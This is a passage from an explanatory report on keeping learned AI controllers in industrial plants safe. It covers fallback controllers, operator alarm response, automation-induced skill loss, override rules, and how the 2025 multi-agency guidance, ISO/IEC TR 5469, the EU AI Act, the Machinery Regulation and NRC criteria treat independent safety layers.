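**Reduced operation** keeps the plant running at a lower level. A data centre can slow its servers when the cooling weakens, and halving the heat roughly doubles the time before the hall overheats. Reduced operation works only if the plant is stable at part load and the reduction doesn't harm its neighbours. The second condition wasn't met at the Spanish solar plants, where cutting output also cut the reactive power the plants absorbed.

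Staged disconnection cuts off the least important equipment first, and the rest only if the danger continues. There must be enough time between stages to see whether the previous one helped, but in Spain only two seconds passed between the start of load shedding and the loss of the lines to France. The measurement that triggers each stage must also reflect the actual danger, which is why the panel recommended that defence plans respond to fast changes in voltage. For an overvoltage, the first stage could connect shunt reactors automatically. EPRI considers such schemes effective but says few exist in Spain.

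A fallback controller can also keep the plant running, as the conventional rules do in Google's data centres. The tank's fallback only had to close a valve, but this kind has to keep controlling for as long as the plant needs to run, and the proof that it can recover has to cover what neighbouring plants may do in the meantime. The proof also assumes that the equipment works. A controller cannot cool a hall if the pumps have lost power, so the owner needs spare pumps and a separate electricity supply.

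Coordinated protection settings address the cascade itself. If Spain limited normal operation to 420 kV, as most of Europe does, and generators stayed connected up to 435 or 440 kV, the margin would be 15 to 20 kV instead of the previous 5 kV or none. Delays can be coordinated too. If automatic reactors act within half a second, a power plant that waits one second before disconnecting gives them time to lower the voltage. The plant's transformers and electronics have to withstand the high voltage for that second, and some older equipment may not.

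Someone also has to know the settings and check that owners apply them. This is far from happening for the smallest plants. On the day of the blackout, Spain's local grid operators could not even see how much electricity generators below 1 MW were producing.

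## Human operators, standards and law

Operators are another layer of protection, with a response time and an error rate. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and the voltage rose faster than they could act. Unlike a float switch, however, a person may recognise a danger that nobody listed in advance. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) gives operators three possible roles in a risk analysis: their action can start an accident, their response to an alarm can count as an independent layer, and they can form part of a safety function.

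### What an alarm response is worth

An operator who hears an alarm has to work out what it means before responding. In a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann estimated the probability that a control room crew will have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the first signal | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 100% |
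| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, so they are a rough guide at best.

Suppose the tank has a high-level alarm with its own gauge at 2 m and a trip at 2.6 m. At full inflow with the outflow stopped, the level rises from the alarm to the trip in 60 seconds, so the operator will almost certainly be too late to prevent the trip. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by only 1 litre a second, the same rise takes 20 minutes, and the operator will probably prevent it.

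Companies usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, even when the operator has plenty of time to respond. They also expect a written procedure and an alarm that the original fault cannot disable. IEC 61511 also caps the credit at 10 for alarms that run through the ordinary control system, as most do.

The credit should apply only to the demands that leave enough time. If the learned controller causes one demand a year and half of them develop slowly, the tank overflows

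0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00275 times a year

or once in about 360 years. That is better than once in 200 years without the alarm, but an owner who applied the factor of 10 to every demand would expect one overflow in 2,000 years.

Operators, like automatic safety devices, also need accurate measurements of the plant's state, even when they have plenty of time to act. At Buncefield and Texas City, operators had hours to act, but their gauges gave false readings.

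Too many alarms can be as bad as none. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Programs that detect unusual behaviour can add to this load. The detector described earlier would produce about 26 false alarms a month. If there is one real fault a month, about 96 per cent of its alarms are false, and operators may reasonably start to ignore it. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to compare false alarms with real faults in this way.

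### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones that are too hard to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill at controlling the plant and a sense of its current condition. Operators acquire both by controlling the plant themselves, and automation takes away that practice.

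Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. She also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or by methods the person cannot follow, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

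Her argument applies to proposals that a person should approve every command. A controller that acts every five minutes sends about 105,000 commands a year. If one of them is dangerous, the operator has to spot it after approving tens of thousands of harmless ones. Some dangerous commands also look normal, and to spot those the operator would have to predict the plant's response better than the controller does.

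#### Evidence of skill loss

The best measurements of skill loss come from outside process plants. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

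Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. The share of patients in whom they found such a growth without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

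Both results fit Bainbridge's argument, though neither gives a rate of skill loss for a chemical plant. The pilots' difficulties are more relevant because a control room operator's main task in an emergency is also to work out what is happening, while moving the valve is usually easy.

If five crews each practised running the ENEOS column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the owner would lose only about 5.5 per cent of the controller's saving. Crews would still need a simulator to practise for rare emergencies, since nobody should create them on the real column. CISA and its partners also recommend training people to check a program's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

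### Override and return to manual control

Operators can stop the learned controller or bypass a trip, and these overrides need different rules. Anyone in the control room should be able to stop the controller without asking permission, because doing so hands the plant to a system that engineers understand better. Bypassing a trip removes protection, so it should require a second person's approval, a time limit and substitute protection.

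When the learned controller stops, the fallback controller should take over first and the operator later, if at all. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in the middle of an emergency doesn't have that time, unless the fallback controller can hold the plant for half an hour. The display should show why the switch happened and which measurements are in doubt, or the operator may hand control back to the learned controller too early.

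### The guidance of December 2025

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the source of the earlier table of Purdue levels, the nine agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reason is that such models can invent plausible but false information. They use softer wording for AI in general, saying that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

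The strongest sentence does not apply to the learned controllers at Google, Trane's sites, ENEOS and Fadhili, because they are not language models. It would clearly apply to a language-model agent with permission to change trip levels.

For AI that controls equipment, the agencies advise owners to

1. limit active control without a person in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them,
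2. set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and
3. revise their safety procedures to include the new ways of failing, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

| Plant | Does a person approve each command? | Published way back to conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | No | Automatic when a monitor finds a broken constraint, or by an operator |
| Trane trials | No | Automatic after a large enough violation or a missing command, or by a person |
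| ENEOS column | No, after six months in which operators entered the commands | By an operator |
| Fadhili gas plant | No | Not described |

All four installations predate the guidance, but they do not necessarily conflict with it, since the agencies ask for limits on such control rather than a ban. Google and Trane come closest to the advice on thresholds. The public accounts give too little detail to judge whether any of the four owners revised their safety procedures as the agencies recommend.

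The agencies are right to want people involved, but having them approve each command is the wrong approach for fast hazards. People are more useful setting the controller's limits and reviewing its tests before it runs, and investigating every switch to the fallback afterwards. The guidance allows this, because it suggests using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person steps in.

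The agencies suggest that, as an owner gains experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to the detection of unusual patterns. This could catch faults that no single limit reveals, but a detector trained on past data may miss a new danger, so it should supplement the tank's trip at 2.6 m, not replace it.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The agencies say that current international AI standards mostly cover office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

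### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

The main international document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The float switch and relay that protect the tank from a learned controller fall under the second.

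TR 5469 also grades each use of AI by its effect on safety. A use belongs to level C if the learned controller is not part of the trip but can change how often the trip must act. Level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function at all, because it is kept separate and its behaviour is limited. The tank's controller belongs to level C even if its wiring is separate, because a controller that keeps the tank fuller raises the demand rate on the trip.

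TR 5469 sorts AI techniques used inside a safety function into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing functional safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A small model whose every output engineers can check might belong to the first class, unlike a large neural network that determines when to trip.

A technical report contains information, not requirements, so nobody can certify a plant against TR 5469. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification to succeed it, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three situations in its summary of the new series and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which will give examples of use, was still a committee draft when its comment period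 closed on 11 April 2026, so owners who install a learned controller now should not plan around its final wording.

### Safety components in European law

The European Union regulates learned components mainly through the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed both.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
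| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk components of regulated products; new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The first date comes from CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance website, and the other two from the amending regulation.

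#### The AI Act

Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned program that decides when to trip the tank's pump qualifies. A program used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

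The tank's learned controller is a difficult case because its owner bought it to store more liquid, which is optimisation, but if it fails, it can command full flow into a nearly full tank of flammable liquid. Whether this "would endanger" anyone depends on whether the assessor counts the independent trip. The controller's failure normally causes only a shutdown if there is a working trip, but causes a spill if there isn't. The new provisions do not settle whether to count the trip. Counting it would reward owners for good protection, but it would also exempt a controller from the rules because of a device that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands.

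A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU laws, or serves one of the listed uses. For infrastructure, the list covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned safety component in a large data centre or a gas network could therefore be high-risk, while the same component in a chemical plant might not be.

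The AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems or stop them in a safe state, which is possible only if a safe state exists. The Act also requires these systems to be robust and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It does not require those plans to exclude learned components.

Systems already in service when the rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear how this applies to a controller that retrains every day, because its network structure may stay the same for years while its decisions change completely.

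#### The Machinery Regulation

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a component counts as a safety component only if it has a safety function, is sold separately and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A learned controller that only optimises a compressor has no safety function, so it does not qualify, but the compressor's control system still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements.

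One of these nearly requires a fixed safety layer. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If the tank's pump and its control system count as machinery, a controller that could raise the trip level to 3.5 m would break this rule. A controller that could only lower the trip level would probably comply, if stopping is safe.

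The regulation also requires that machines whose behaviour evolves stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct them at any time. But it does not ban machine learning in safety functions, since it lists safety components that use machine learning among the products that need a third-party assessment.

The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and required the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, calls the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". The criticism is fair about the AI-specific duties, but other regulated products face the same wait, and the ban on hazardous changes to safety limits applies to machinery from January 2027.

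### The US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has so far relied mainly on rules that do not depend on the technology. According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), a review found the existing regulations flexible enough to cover many new uses of AI, though the agency was considering more specific requirements. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the review found the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, though they may need to be supplemented. The review also found a gap in training and human factors, the subject of Bainbridge's argument.

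MeriTalk reports that the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators have asked the industry for continuous monitoring, a modular approach and clear documentation. According to an opinion piece in Fierce Network, the NRC now also invests in research on verifying AI and evaluating adaptive systems. The piece describes this as an admission that AI differs from conventional software.

Older rules can help contain a learned controller without requiring anyone to understand it. For example, Criterion 24 of the NRC's general design criteria requires protection and control systems to be separate enough that a control system failure leaves adequate protection intact. But the criterion gives engineers no method for showing that a neural network inside the protection system will work.

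### Which rules require a fixed layer

| Document | Legal force | Position on a non-learned layer |
|---|---|---|
| NRC Criterion 24 | Binding for US power reactors | Requires separate protection, whatever technology controls the plant |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Requires safety limits that the machine cannot change hazardously; permits learned safety components |
| AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires a way for people to intervene; names backup plans as an option |
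| IEC 61511 | A standard that regulators often treat as good practice | Requires independent protection where the risk analysis relies on it; one route to SIL 2 in the 2003 edition excludes AI |
| TR 5469 | None | Describes non-AI protection around AI |
| Nine-agency guidance | None | Recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems |

None of these documents requires every learned controller to have a non-learned safety layer. The binding ones require separation, fixed limits or human control, and a conventional trip is usually the easiest way to comply.

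An owner in the EU could probably add a learned level controller to the storage tank without having to meet the AI requirements of either the machinery law or the AI Act, because the tank itself is not machinery and storing chemicals is not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. The duty to keep a working trip would then come from ordinary process safety law and IEC 61511, so it would depend on a risk analysis that someone has to reopen when the new controller is installed.
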